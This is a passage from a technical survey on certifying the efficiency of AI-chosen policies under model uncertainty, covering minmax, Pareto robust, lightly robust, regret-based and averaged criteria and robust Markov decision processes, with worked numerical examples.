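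An example from the previous section shows that the hull-based and set-based versions differ. One policy returns (10, 0) in one model and (0, 10) in the other, while a second policy returns (6, 6) in both. Since (6, 6) dominates neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10), the first policy is set-based efficient. But (6, 6) does dominate their average, (5, 5), so the first policy is not hull-based efficient.

### Which version implies which

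The implications depend on how the definitions treat ties. A policy is *strictly* efficient if no other policy is at least as good for everyone, and *weakly* efficient if no policy is better for everyone. Strict efficiency implies ordinary efficiency, which implies weak efficiency. Changing "dominates" in the same way gives a strict and a weak variant of each minmax version.

For the strict variants,

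$$\text{point-based} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{hull-based} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{set-based},$$

and the same chain holds for the weak variants when there are finitely many models. The reason is that if every outcome of a rival is at least as good as some outcome of $\pi$, or some average of them, then the rival's worst values can't be lower than those of $\pi$.

For the ordinary variants, hull-based efficiency still implies set-based efficiency, as Bokrantz and Fredriksson proved, but point-based efficiency implies neither. Suppose the only available policies are T and V, and V returns (4, 4) in both models. T and V have the same worst values, so both are point-based efficient. But T's outcomes, (4, 9) and (9, 4), are each better than (4, 4) for one stakeholder and equal for the other, so V is neither set-based nor hull-based efficient. Software that treated a point-based certificate as a set-based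 one would therefore wrongly accept V.

None of the minmax versions implies efficiency in even one model, as R shows. The converse fails too. Suppose one policy returns (0, 10) in model 1 and (10, 0) in model 2, and a rival returns (11, 0) in model 1 and (0, 11) in model 2. Neither dominates the other in either model, so both are efficient in both models. But the rival defeats the first policy under the set-based version, because (11, 0) dominates (10, 0) and (0, 11) dominates (0, 10). The definition allows these comparisons between returns from different models because an outcome set does not record which model produced each outcome.

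### When each stakeholder faces separate uncertainty

The three versions coincide when each stakeholder's return depends on a separate unknown. Formally, suppose $\mathcal U = \mathcal U_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal U_k$ and stakeholder $i$'s return depends only on the part of the model in $\mathcal U_i$. Any combination of parts is then possible, including the one in which everyone gets their worst value. So $w(\pi)$ is itself an outcome of $\pi$, and every other outcome is at least as good for everyone. It follows that

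$$F(\pi) + \mathbb{R}^k_{\ge} = \{w(\pi)\} + \mathbb{R}^k_{\ge},$$

an identity that Eichfelder and Quintana (2022), in *Set-based Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations*, use for computation. The convex hull satisfies the same identity, so all three versions reduce to comparing worst values, in their strict and weak variants too.

If the two stakeholders' returns in the table varied separately, T could return (4, 4). R's lowest outcome would still be (6, 5), so R would defeat T under every version.

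The linear problems with interval coefficients from the previous section are of this kind, because each stakeholder's coefficients vary independently of the others'. If the entries of a plan $x$ can't be negative, its worst-value vector is $\underline{C}x$, where $\underline{C}$ contains the lower bounds of the coefficients. A plan is then minmax efficient exactly when it is efficient in the most pessimistic model, $\underline{C}$.

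A computer can check this in polynomial time, whereas checking efficiency for all coefficients is co-NP-complete. For Hladík's plan (6, 6), the pessimistic coefficients are (2, 1.5) and (3, 0.5), and the weights 2 and 1 again certify efficiency. Each stakeholder is guaranteed a return of 21.

This result depends on each person's uncertainty being separate from everyone else's, which is often implausible. A recession or a drought affects many people at once, though not all in the same direction.

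### Other ways to compare sets of outcomes

Ide and colleagues show that the set-based version relies on one of several possible orders on sets, each expressing a different attitude to risk. It uses the "upper" order, so called because the upper end is the bad end when outcomes are costs. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the names "upper" and "lower" although it maximises returns, and the table below does the same.

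| Order | A rival eliminates $\pi$ if | Attitude to risk | Policies that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | every outcome of the rival dominates some outcome of $\pi$ | cautious, compares bad outcomes | R, T |
| Lower | for every outcome of $\pi$, the rival has one that dominates it | optimistic, compares good outcomes | P, T |
| Combined ("set less") | both conditions hold | undecided between caution and optimism | P, R, T |
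| Alternative | either condition holds | unwilling to lose out at either end | T |
| Certainly less | every outcome of the rival dominates every outcome of $\pi$ | reluctant to eliminate anything | P, R, S, T |

P survives under the lower order because no rival has an outcome that dominates P's (9, 8), but R does not, because (9, 8) dominates both of its outcomes. Under the combined order, R eliminates S because R's (8, 7) dominates both of S's outcomes and both of R's outcomes dominate S's (3, 2). Under the "certainly less" order, S survives because R's (6, 5) does not dominate S's (7, 6).

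A policy that survives under the upper or the lower order also survives under the combined order. Ide and colleagues show that the converse is false with an example of a policy that survives only under the combined order. They recommend the combined order for drawing up a shortlist before anyone has settled on an attitude to risk. The alternative order is much stricter, because a policy survives only if it survives under both the upper and the lower order. In our example, only T does, and it breaks the safety limit in both models.

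### Scoring before or after taking the worst case

People usually turn the return vector into a single score with a *scalarizing function* to pick one policy or to search through infinitely many. Examples are a weighted sum, the lowest return among the stakeholders, and the product that Nash bargaining maximises. Under uncertainty, one can take each stakeholder's worst return across the models and then score those returns, or score the outcome in each model and then take the worst score. Tu and colleagues show that the two procedures can select different policies.

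The bargaining solver from davidad's proposal illustrates this. Take the disagreement point as zero. P, R and S each have one model that is worst for both stakeholders, so their worst products are 2, 30 and 6 whether the solver takes the worst values before or after multiplying. T's worst values are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, but the product of its returns is 36 in each model. A solver that takes the worst values first therefore picks R, with 30, while one that multiplies the returns in each model and then takes the lowest product picks T, with 36.

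Tu and colleagues advise taking the worst values first (or applying another summary of risk) if the policy will run many times and its aggregate performance matters, and scoring first if each individual run matters. A policy adopted once for a whole society seems to fall under the second case, which would favour T even though T breaks the safety limit.

The order makes no difference if the score is the lowest return among the stakeholders, because the minimum over stakeholders and the minimum over models can be taken in either order. R scores 5 and T scores 4 both ways. The order also doesn't matter for a weighted sum if the models have known probabilities and we use expected values instead of worst cases.

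### Which policies a score can find

Scores matter to theorists because they turn a question about sets into an ordinary optimization problem. Bokrantz and Fredriksson asked which set-based efficient policies this method can find if it scores first and then takes the worst case. Their answer depends on two properties of scores, given here for returns:

- A score is *strictly increasing* if it rises whenever every stakeholder's return rises.
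- A score is *strongly increasing* if it rises whenever one return vector dominates another.

A weighted sum with positive weights is strongly increasing. The lowest return is only strictly increasing, because it stays the same when only the better-off stakeholder gains.

A policy is set-based efficient if it has the best worst-case score for some strongly increasing score. Suppose a rival policy defeats it. Then every outcome of the rival dominates some outcome of the policy and so scores higher than that outcome. The rival's worst score is therefore higher than the policy's, which contradicts the assumption that the policy's worst score was the best.

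The necessary condition is that every set-based efficient policy $\pi^*$ has the best worst-case score for some strictly increasing score. The proof constructs one from the policy's own outcomes. In terms of returns, the score of a vector $y$ is

$$u(y) = \max_{m \in \mathcal U}\; \min_i \big( y_i - v_i(\pi^*, m) \big),$$

which is the largest margin by which $y$ exceeds some outcome of $\pi^*$ for every stakeholder. The worst score of $\pi^*$ itself is 0. If a rival's worst score were positive, each of its outcomes would be better for everyone than some outcome of $\pi^*$, so the rival would defeat it. For T, the worst scores are 0 for T, −3 for R, −6 for S and −7 for P.

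This score is a maximum of minimums, which is hard to optimise over infinitely many policies. The tractable scores are the *concave* ones, for which the score of an average of two vectors is at least the average of their scores. (When the outcomes are costs, the tractable functions are convex.) With known returns, concave scores are enough to find every efficient policy. Under uncertainty they are not, as Bokrantz and Fredriksson show with a counterexample, given here with their costs turned into returns:

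| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 4) |
| K | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 5) |

All blends of J and K are also available, and returns change in proportion to the blend, so the problem is convex. J is set-based efficient. Each of J's outcomes gives at least one stakeholder 4. In model 2, any blend that includes some of K gives both stakeholders less than 4, so the blend's outcome in that model cannot dominate any outcome of J.

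But no strictly increasing, concave score selects J, because K's worst score is always higher. K's worst score is that of (3, 3). J's worst score is at most the average of the scores of (4, 1) and (1, 4). By concavity, that average is at most the score of the midpoint (2.5, 2.5), which is lower than the score of (3, 3).

Missing J may not matter much. One way to select it is to use the best-off stakeholder's return as the score, which gives J a worst score of 4 and K a worst score of 3. But few people would want an AI system to maximise that return.

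The hull-based version excludes J, because all of K's outcomes dominate (2.5, 2.5). It was designed to fit concave scores. Every hull-based efficient policy is optimal for some strictly increasing, concave score, and every policy that is optimal for a strongly increasing, concave score is hull-based efficient. Bokrantz and Fredriksson also prove that no definition in a broad family can admit more policies than the hull-based one and still have each policy be optimal for some increasing, concave score.

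Weighted sums do worse because under uncertainty they also miss some hull-based efficient policies, although they can find every efficient policy in a convex problem with known returns. In another of Bokrantz and Fredriksson's examples, again converted to returns, a compromise plan yields (4, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4) in three models. A second plan yields (6, 0), (6, 3) and (3.5, 3), and a third favours the other stakeholder to the same degree. For any weights that add up to 1, the compromise has a worst weighted sum of 2 and one of the other two plans has at least 3, so weighted sums never select the compromise.

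Yet the compromise is the only available plan, even counting blends, that guarantees each stakeholder 2, so omitting it is more serious than omitting J. Taking the worst values before applying the weights would avoid this omission, since with equal weights the compromise then scores 2 and the other two plans score 1.75.

Another standard method sets a minimum return for every stakeholder but one and maximises the remaining stakeholder's return. It can find every efficient policy when returns are known, but Ehrgott and colleagues showed that it too misses some set-based efficient policies when returns are uncertain.

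### What current algorithms can compute

Finding one minmax efficient policy is often easy. Suppose there are finitely many models, the policies form a convex set, and every stakeholder's return in each model is a concave function of the policy. Choose a concave, strongly increasing score $u$ and solve

$$\max_{\pi,\, t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(v(\pi, m)) \ge t \ \text{ for every } m \in \mathcal U.$$

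This is the *epigraph* form of the problem, which replaces the worst case with a variable $t$ and one constraint per model. If the returns are linear and the score is a weighted sum, the problem is a linear program, so duality gives a short proof that the solution is optimal. By the sufficient condition, this also proves that the policy is set-based and hull-based efficient. The approach works for large problems, including a radiotherapy plan by Bokrantz and Fredriksson with 24,612 variables and 27 scenarios.

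Finding all the set-based efficient policies is much harder. Eichfelder and Quintana extend the epigraph form to several objectives without combining them into one score. In terms of returns, their method chooses a policy and $p$ vectors of targets, with one target per stakeholder in each vector. For every target vector and every model, at least one stakeholder's return must reach their target in that vector. The method treats all the targets as objectives and looks for weakly efficient solutions.

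The policies the method finds are always weakly set-based efficient, and a larger $p$ can only add to them. With $k$ stakeholders and $M$ models, $k^M$ target vectors are enough to find all such policies. This is the number of ways to name, for each model, one stakeholder who must reach their target. It is 4 for two stakeholders and two models, 1,024 for two stakeholders and ten models, and about 3.5 billion for three stakeholders and twenty models. If each stakeholder faces separate uncertainty, $k$ target vectors are enough. The method also needs bounds on the returns in advance, and Eichfelder and Quintana report no numerical tests.

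*A Quasi-Newton Method to Solve Uncertain Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for one policy at a time. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds that policy's worst outcomes, those that dominate none of its other outcomes. It then looks for a small change to the policy that improves every stakeholder's return in the models that produce those outcomes. It makes the change and repeats these steps until it finds no further improvement.

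The method works for finite sets of models and smooth objectives. Unlike an earlier Newton method, it does not require the objectives to be strongly convex. However, the convergence theorem concerns *stationary* points, where no small change improves everyone's worst outcome. Without convexity, a very different plan might still be better for everyone, so reaching a stationary point does not by itself prove that a plan is efficient.

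Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on 18 small problems with two or three objectives, at most 20 variables and between 10 and 40 scenarios. Average running times ranged from half a second to 99 seconds, and the slowest run took almost seven minutes. A separate example with two variables, three objectives and 100 scenarios took about ten seconds on average. These problems are tiny compared with a model of an economy, or even a detailed model of a hospital. For models that large, the practical choice today is to pick a concave score and accept that it will miss some set-based efficient policies.

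### What a minmax certificate guarantees

R can receive a minmax certificate under all three versions. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, R gives the stakeholders at least 6 and 5, and none of the other three policies guarantees either of them as much. This guarantee is useful, but it does not show that R is efficient in the world, since P dominates R in model 1 and S dominates it in model 2. A set-based certificate without the worst values gives even less information about what anyone will receive, since T can have one too.

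A certificate of efficiency in every model remains valid when evidence rules out some of the models, but a minmax certificate may not. For example, if observations rule out model 2, all three minmax versions reduce to ordinary efficiency in model 1. R is then no longer minmax efficient, because P gives both stakeholders higher returns, even though their guaranteed returns from R have risen from (6, 5) to (8, 7).

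## Worst-case policies that are still dominated, and criteria meant to repair this

A minmax certificate covers only a policy's worst outcomes, so a policy can earn one even if it gives up achievable gains when the worst case doesn't happen. For example, a policy R2 added to the table might return (7, 6) in model 1 and (6, 5) in model 2, while R returns (8, 7) and (6, 5). Both stakeholders do better with R if model 1 is true and equally well with either policy if model 2 is true, so neither has a reason to prefer R2.

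Yet R2 has the same worst values as R, so it is point-based efficient. It is also set-based and hull-based efficient, because R's outcome (6, 5) equals R2's worst outcome and dominates nothing in R2's outcome set or its hull. The strict variants don't help either, because R and R2 have equal worst values and so both fail them.

### Efficiency across models

The natural repair is to treat every pair of stakeholder and model as a separate objective. Policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ *across models* if

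$$v_i(\pi', m) \ge v_i(\pi, m) \quad \text{for every stakeholder } i \text{ and every model } m \in \mathcal U,$$

with strict inequality for at least one pair. A policy is *efficient across models* if no available policy dominates it in this sense. According to Groetzner and Werner, whose work on regret comes up below, Botte and Schöbel introduced the idea in 2019 as "multi-scenario efficiency". It is one of several ways to order policies by stakeholder and scenario together. Engau and Sigler, in *Pareto solutions in multicriteria optimization under uncertainty*, arrange the efficient sets from six such orderings into a hierarchy.

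In the table, each policy now has four scores. R2 fails the test because R is at least as good on all four and better on two. P, S and T pass because each has the highest return in at least one column: P for the first stakeholder in model 1, S for the second stakeholder in model 2, and T in the other two. R isn't highest in any column, but it also passes because no other policy is at least as good in all four.

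Passing is therefore weak evidence for a policy, since even P passes. With three stakeholders and twenty models there are sixty columns, and a policy passes if it has the highest return, without a tie, in any one of them. Widening the uncertainty set adds columns, so, ties aside, it can only make the test easier. Efficiency in every model, by contrast, becomes harder to achieve as the set grows.

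Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. If a policy fails, some rival is at least as good for everyone whichever model is true, so there is no reason to keep the policy. Any policy that is efficient in every model passes, because a rival that dominates it across models must dominate it in at least one of them. The test is best used to discard policies, and it discards R2 but not R.

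### Pareto robustly optimal solutions

Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, applied this idea to ordinary robust optimization, with a single objective and many scenarios. A solution is *Pareto robustly optimal* (PRO) if it has the highest possible worst-case return and no other solution is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) describes this as a problem with one objective per scenario, so there are infinitely many objectives when the scenarios fill a region. If only one solution has the highest worst-case return, it is PRO, because any solution that dominated it would have a worst-case return at least as high.

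Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, give a general form of the test that Iancu and Trichakis devised for linear problems. Let $f(x, p)$ be the return of plan $x$ in scenario $p$. Take a plan $x^*$ that is optimal in the worst case, choose any scenario $\hat p$ in the interior of the uncertainty set, and solve

$$\max_{y} \; f(y, \hat p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(y, p) \ge f(x^*, p) \ \text{ for every } p \in \mathcal U.$$

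The constraint allows only plans that are at least as good as $x^*$ in every scenario. If one of them beats $x^*$ at $\hat p$, it dominates $x^*$. If none does, $x^*$ is PRO. The best $y$ is itself PRO, so the test also finds a replacement for a dominated $x^*$.

Checking for an improvement in the single scenario $\hat p$ is enough. The proof requires the uncertainty set to be convex and returns to be affine in the scenario, so that the return at a weighted average of two scenarios is the same weighted average of their returns. Suppose some $y$ is at least as good as $x^*$ everywhere in the set and strictly better in a scenario $\bar p$. Because $\hat p$ is in the interior, it is a weighted average of $\bar p$ and some other scenario in the set, with positive weight on $\bar p$. Since $y$ is at least as good as $x^*$ in that other scenario, it is strictly better in $\hat p$.

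The cost is modest. Iancu and Trichakis show that, for linear problems, verifying or finding a PRO solution takes optimization problems of the same complexity as the original robust problem. Efficiency for all coefficients, by contrast, is co-NP-complete to test. A rival can refute that property by winning under only *some* coefficients, but to refute efficiency across models it must hold up under *all* of them. The plus sign in the earlier condition on the direction $d$ of a change therefore becomes a minus:

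$$C_c d - C_\Delta |d| \ge 0.$$

The minus sign makes the set of suitable directions convex, so linear programming can search it without trying every sign pattern.

Adelhütte and colleagues give an example of choices that tie in the worst case but differ in other scenarios. A logistics company may open five hubs and earns rewards for shipping between them. In the worst case, every choice of five hubs earns 25, so a worst-case optimizer has no reason to prefer one to another. But two particular hubs may turn out to be more valuable than the worst case assumes. Choices that include both are PRO and earn up to 30, while those that include neither still earn 25.

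The same kind of test works for several stakeholders and a finite list of models. It considers the policies that are at least as good as the tested one for every stakeholder under every model, and selects the one with the largest sum of returns across stakeholders and models. For R2, the candidates are R2 itself, with a sum of 24, and R, with a sum of 26. R therefore replaces R2, and no other policy is at least as good as R in all four columns.

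Iancu and Trichakis compared PRO solutions with ordinary worst-case solutions in portfolio optimization, inventory management and project management, and found a significant potential upside. The upside is only potential because the worst returns are equal by definition, so a PRO solution does better only if a scenario occurs in which their returns differ. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2024) write in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier–Motzkin Elimination lens* that robust problems in practice usually have several worst-case optimal solutions, which can perform very differently outside the worst case.

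Others have extended the idea beyond linear problems. Adelhütte and colleagues show that PRO solutions remain tractable in semidefinite programming, where the unknown is a matrix, and *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* studies nonlinear problems with convex uncertainty sets. For Markov decision processes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that at least one worst-case optimal policy, though not necessarily every one, is Pareto optimal when each model is treated as a separate objective.

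### Decisions that adapt as uncertainty resolves

Whether a policy is dominated depends on which policies it is compared with, and a plan that fixes every step in advance may be compared with too few. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a simplified radiotherapy problem. A tumour has two parts, and each needs a dose between 50 and 60. The clinic gives a first dose, measures what each part needs, then gives a second dose. Each dose must be between 20 and 40, and the total must meet the needs of both parts. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total, so a lower total is better.

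A plan that fixes both doses in advance has to total 60 to cover the worst case. Any split will do, and all these plans are PRO, since each gives exactly 60 whatever the measurements show. But the clinic can use the measurements to choose the second dose, and then the split matters:

| Doses needed | First dose 25, second adapted | First dose 35, second adapted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
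|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

After a first dose of 35, the total is at least 55, because the second dose is at least 20. A first dose of 25 instead never leads to a higher total and sometimes leads to a lower one. Any first dose from 20 to 30 allows the lowest possible total in every case, but the PRO test accepts anything from 20 to 40.

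A solution is *Pareto adaptive robustly optimal* if it is worst-case optimal and no other worst-case optimal combination of first decision and adaptive rule dominates it. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) introduced the idea in a specialised setting. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, linear two-stage problems always have such a first decision and that some piecewise linear rule has the property. Simple linear rules are sometimes enough to achieve the best worst case, but less often enough for this stronger property. In a facility-location study, solutions with or close to this property did substantially better outside the worst case than PRO solutions.

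The first dose of 35 has the same weakness that P had before anyone thought of policy U. The dose's certificate was valid among fixed plans, but a policy outside that set was better. For an AI system that can observe and react, a certificate should also cover alternative policies that react.

### Three less pessimistic criteria

Replacing R2 with R loses nothing, but it doesn't make worst-case reasoning any less pessimistic. The lecture *Introduction to Robust Optimization* (Iancu, 2024) presents a portfolio example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski with 199 risky assets and cash, which earns a certain 5%. The risky assets have higher expected returns, up to 35%, but each could lose money. If all of them can do as badly as possible at once, holding only cash is the unique worst-case optimum. It is therefore PRO, and the repair changes nothing.

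One remedy is to use a smaller uncertainty set. In the same example, excluding scenarios in which too many assets do badly together raises the guaranteed return to 10% or 12%, depending on the shape of the set, with at most a 0.5% risk of falling short. The 0.5% bound assumes the assets' returns are independent, which is least plausible in a financial crisis.

Another remedy is to keep the set and compare policies differently. The table repeats the worst values and adds two alternatives, explained below. Lower regret is better.

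| Policy | Worst values | Largest regrets | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | (7, 5) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| R | (6, 5) | (3, 2) | (7, 6) |
| R2 | (6, 5) | (3, 3) | (6.5, 5.5) |
| S | (3, 2) | (6, 7) | (5, 4) |
| T | (4, 4) | (5, 2) | (6.5, 6.5) |

### Light robustness and the price of robustness

Light robustness limits how much anyone may lose in the nominal model and compares worst cases only among policies within that limit. Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021), in *The price of multiobjective robustness*, analyse a version for several objectives. For each policy that is efficient in the nominal model, this version keeps every policy that gives each stakeholder at least the efficient policy's nominal value minus a tolerance $\varepsilon$ (which can differ between stakeholders). It then selects the kept policies whose worst values no other kept policy dominates. A policy is *lightly robust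 efficient* if it is selected for at least one nominally efficient policy.

This comparison leaves out R2 for now and treats model 1 as nominal. If the starting policy is P, only P qualifies at tolerances below 1. At a tolerance of 1, R also qualifies and replaces P because R's worst values are much better. If the starting policy is T, T stays selected until the tolerance reaches 2, when R qualifies and replaces it.

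Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas prove that for every lightly robust policy at a lower tolerance, there is one at a higher tolerance whose worst values are at least as good for everyone. They also prove that for every policy that is efficient in the nominal model, some lightly robust policy leaves nobody more than $\varepsilon$ worse off in that model. Both results concern whole sets of policies, so they don't guarantee that any particular lightly robust policy is a good compromise.

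To help people choose, they define a *price of robustness*. With $m_0$ as the nominal model and $W$ as the set of point-based efficient policies,

$$\text{price}(\pi) = \min_{\bar\pi \in W} \; \max_i \; \big| v_i(\pi, m_0) - v_i(\bar\pi, m_0) \big|.$$

The *price of robustness* is the largest change in any stakeholder's nominal return when $\pi$ is replaced by the nearest minmax efficient policy. The *gain of robustness* is the largest change in any stakeholder's worst value from the same switch. Moving from P to R has a price of 1 and a gain of 4, so most people would switch. In a worked example with two objectives and three scenarios, Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas find prices of 2, 1.5 and 0 for three plans, with gains of 2, 1 and 0. The third plan's price and gain are both 0 because it is already minmax efficient. They expect people who favour either of the first two plans to keep it unless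 they are very cautious, or to look for a lightly robust plan with a smaller loss.

The price counts improvements as if they were losses. Moving from T to R has a price of 4, but those 4 units are a gain for the first stakeholder, and the only loss is 2 units for the second. For the same reason, a lemma in the paper is only partly correct. A tolerance equal to the price is always enough to reach a minmax efficient policy, but the lemma's further claim that no smaller tolerance is enough is false, since a tolerance of 2 already leads from T to R.

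Someone still has to choose the tolerance. *Approximating Multiple Robust Optimization Solutions in One Pass via Proximal Point Methods* (2024) describes having to set the trade-off between nominal and worst-case performance in advance as one of the main obstacles to using robust optimization. Its method computes a range of trade-offs, exactly for a class of linear problems and approximately for others, with roughly the computation needed for two solutions. People could then see how much nominal performance they would lose for each extra unit of caution before choosing a trade-off.

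Light robustness assumes that the nominal model deserves special trust, and it misleads when that trust is misplaced, because the tolerance limits losses only in that model. With a tolerance of 0.5, P is still lightly robust, even though it yields 2 and 1 if model 2 is true. Like the worst-case criterion, light robustness can also accept a dominated policy. If R2 is available and the tolerance is 2, R2 is close enough to P in the nominal model to qualify and has the same worst-case values as R, so it counts as lightly robust even though R dominates it across models.

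### Regret

Regret compares a policy with what was attainable. Groetzner and Werner (2022), in *Multiobjective optimization under uncertainty*, define it separately for each stakeholder and model, then take each stakeholder's largest regret over the models. In terms of returns,

$$r_i(\pi) = \max_{m \in \mathcal U} \Big( \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} v_i(\pi', m) - v_i(\pi, m) \Big).$$

The best attainable returns are (9, 9) in model 1 and (9, 6) in model 2. R falls short by (1, 2) in model 1 and by (3, 1) in model 2, so its largest regrets are (3, 2). T has the same largest regret for the second stakeholder but a regret of 5 for the first, so R is the only policy with efficient regrets. Groetzner and Werner also define a relative version, which divides each shortfall by the best attainable return, and R is again the only efficient policy.

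Minimising regret is point-based minmax with shifted returns. It subtracts the best attainable return from each stakeholder's return in each model, then compares the worst values as before. After this shift, a model in which every policy gives everyone low returns no longer determines the choice. Suppose a safe policy returns 1 in a recession and 10 otherwise, and a bold policy returns 0 and 20. Minmax favours the safe policy because it returns 1 unit more in the recession. Minimising regret favours the bold policy, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the safe policy.

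Groetzner and Werner try the method on a small flight-planning problem with 13 possible routes, where both cost and exposure to bad weather depend on two uncertain quantities. If those quantities range over a diamond-shaped set, four routes are efficient, with regrets for cost and weather of (5, 17), (7, 13), (9, 7) and (10, 5). Checking the diamond's four corners is enough, because these routes' costs and exposures are linear in the uncertain quantities. With a disc that just encloses the diamond, a fifth route becomes efficient. With a square that encloses the disc, only three routes are efficient, and the one with the least weather regret in the diamond drops out. The set of efficient routes therefore depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, which modellers often choose for convenience.

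Regret is measured against a benchmark that may not correspond to any real option. In model 1, the benchmark is 9 for each stakeholder, but no policy in the table gives both of them 9. Groetzner and Werner suggest comparing policies with the whole efficient set instead, but they leave that for future work.

The benchmark also makes the result sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a policy that returns (0, 0) in model 1 and (15, 0) in model 2. The best attainable return for the first stakeholder in model 2 rises from 9 to 15, so R's largest regrets become (9, 2) and T's become (6, 2). T now beats R, though neither policy's returns have changed and the new policy, with regrets of (9, 9), also loses to T. A stakeholder who can add options could therefore influence the choice without expecting anyone to adopt them.

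*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) applies a similar idea to doubt about the weights on the objectives rather than doubt about the model. Its rule selects an efficient decision whose weighted sum, under the weights least favourable to that decision, is the largest possible fraction of the best attainable sum. In model 1 the rule selects P, which achieves at least eight ninths of the best attainable sum under any weights. This protects the stakeholders against a mistaken judgment about whose interests should count more, but not against an error in the world model.

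### Averaging over models

Averaging requires a probability for each model. With equal probabilities, only R and T are efficient on average, since R dominates P, S and R2. R2 is eliminated because, as long as every model has positive probability, any policy that is efficient on average is also efficient across models. A rival that is no worse for anyone in any model, and better for someone in at least one, must also have a better average for someone. The interior scenario in the PRO test works for the same reason.

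Whether R is efficient on average can be very sensitive to the probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability of model 1. On average, P dominates R if $q$ is above 0.8, S dominates R if $q$ is below one sixth, and T dominates R if $q$ is between one third and three sevenths. At $q = 0.4$, for example, T averages (7, 6) and R averages (6.8, 5.8), but at $q = 0.5$ R is efficient. People who are unsure how the world works will rarely have evidence precise enough to distinguish these two probabilities.

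Averages also hide who bears a loss. T's averages of 6.5 are above the safety limit of 5, but T breaks that limit in both models. The true model is the same on every run, so repeating T doesn't even out the losses as it would if the model were drawn at random each time. If model 1 is true, the first stakeholder gets 4 from T on every run.

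## Results for policies that act over time in an uncertain environment

Each policy in the earlier tables was a single choice with a fixed return in each model. When an AI system acts over many steps, an error in one transition probability can affect everything that happens afterwards. The system also sees the results of its actions, so it may find out which model is true before it finishes.

### Worst-case planning and rectangularity

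A *robust MDP* is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities $P$ could be any member of an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. Julien Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bring together the main results. The basic problem has one stakeholder and asks for

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal U} \; R(\pi, P), \qquad R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

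where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most.

Finding the best policy is easy when $P$ is known, but even calculating the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard when $\mathcal U$ is an arbitrary convex set. The second problem is harder because $\mathcal U$ may link the error in one state to the error in another, whereas a planner can choose the action in each state separately. Policies and transition probabilities otherwise enter the return in much the same way.

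*Rectangularity* is the assumption that there are no such links. A set is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can pick the transition probabilities out of each state independently of the other states. It is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the adversary can also pick them independently for each action. In the second case, the best worst-case value $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal U_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big],$$

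and a computer can solve this by starting from any guess for $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Some *stationary* policy is then optimal, meaning one that treats a state the same way whatever happened before, and it doesn't need to randomise. If the set is only s-rectangular but convex, a stationary policy is still optimal, though it may have to randomise. Grand-Clément also shows that, in a certain sense, no weaker assumption would preserve these properties.

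Even under rectangularity, the optimal stationary policy can involve irrational probabilities. In one two-state example whose inputs are all simple fractions, it takes action 1 with probability $\sqrt 3 - 1$, or about 0.73. A checker that works only with fractions could certify a policy close to this one, but not the policy itself.

The assumption is also often false, because a single unknown, such as how often it rains, may affect many states at once. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the same unknown number $p$ governs both. A high $p$ is bad in one state and a low $p$ is bad in the other, so a policy can hedge and earn 0.25 whatever $p$ is. An analyst who lets $p$ differ between the states can guarantee only 0.

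Progress without rectangularity has been limited. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies uncertainty sets that limit the total error, measured by an Lp norm. It splits each such set into infinitely many rectangular ones, which leads to the first algorithms for evaluating a policy's worst case on these sets. Any other uncertainty set can be approximated by a collection of Lp sets, but an accurate approximation may need impractically many.

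### When the models differ only in rewards

Grand-Clément then considers a list of models that share their states and actions but may differ in rewards and transition probabilities, and compares policies by efficiency across models. This framework also covers several stakeholders, because two people who live in the same world can be represented as two models with different rewards but the same transition probabilities.

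Suppose first that all the entries have the same transition probabilities. A policy's returns are then weighted sums of its expected action counts. These counts are the numbers $y(s,a)$ from the certificates of Baier and colleagues, with later actions discounted. The possible counts form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and so do the possible return vectors. Stationary policies that don't randomise can reach every corner, and randomised stationary policies can reach every other point.

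Policies that use history do no better than stationary ones, so a certificate that compares only stationary policies covers all policies. Every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the returns with positive weights. Maximising such a sum requires solving an ordinary MDP whose reward is the weighted sum of the original rewards. Finding the policy with the best worst case over a finite list of reward functions takes one linear program.

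These results apply when people agree about how the world works but are unsure how much its outcomes are worth, with one exception. If the system can observe its rewards as it acts and only a few reward functions are possible, an early reward may reveal which function is right. A policy whose later actions depend on that reward can then have a better worst case than any stationary policy.

### When the models differ in transitions

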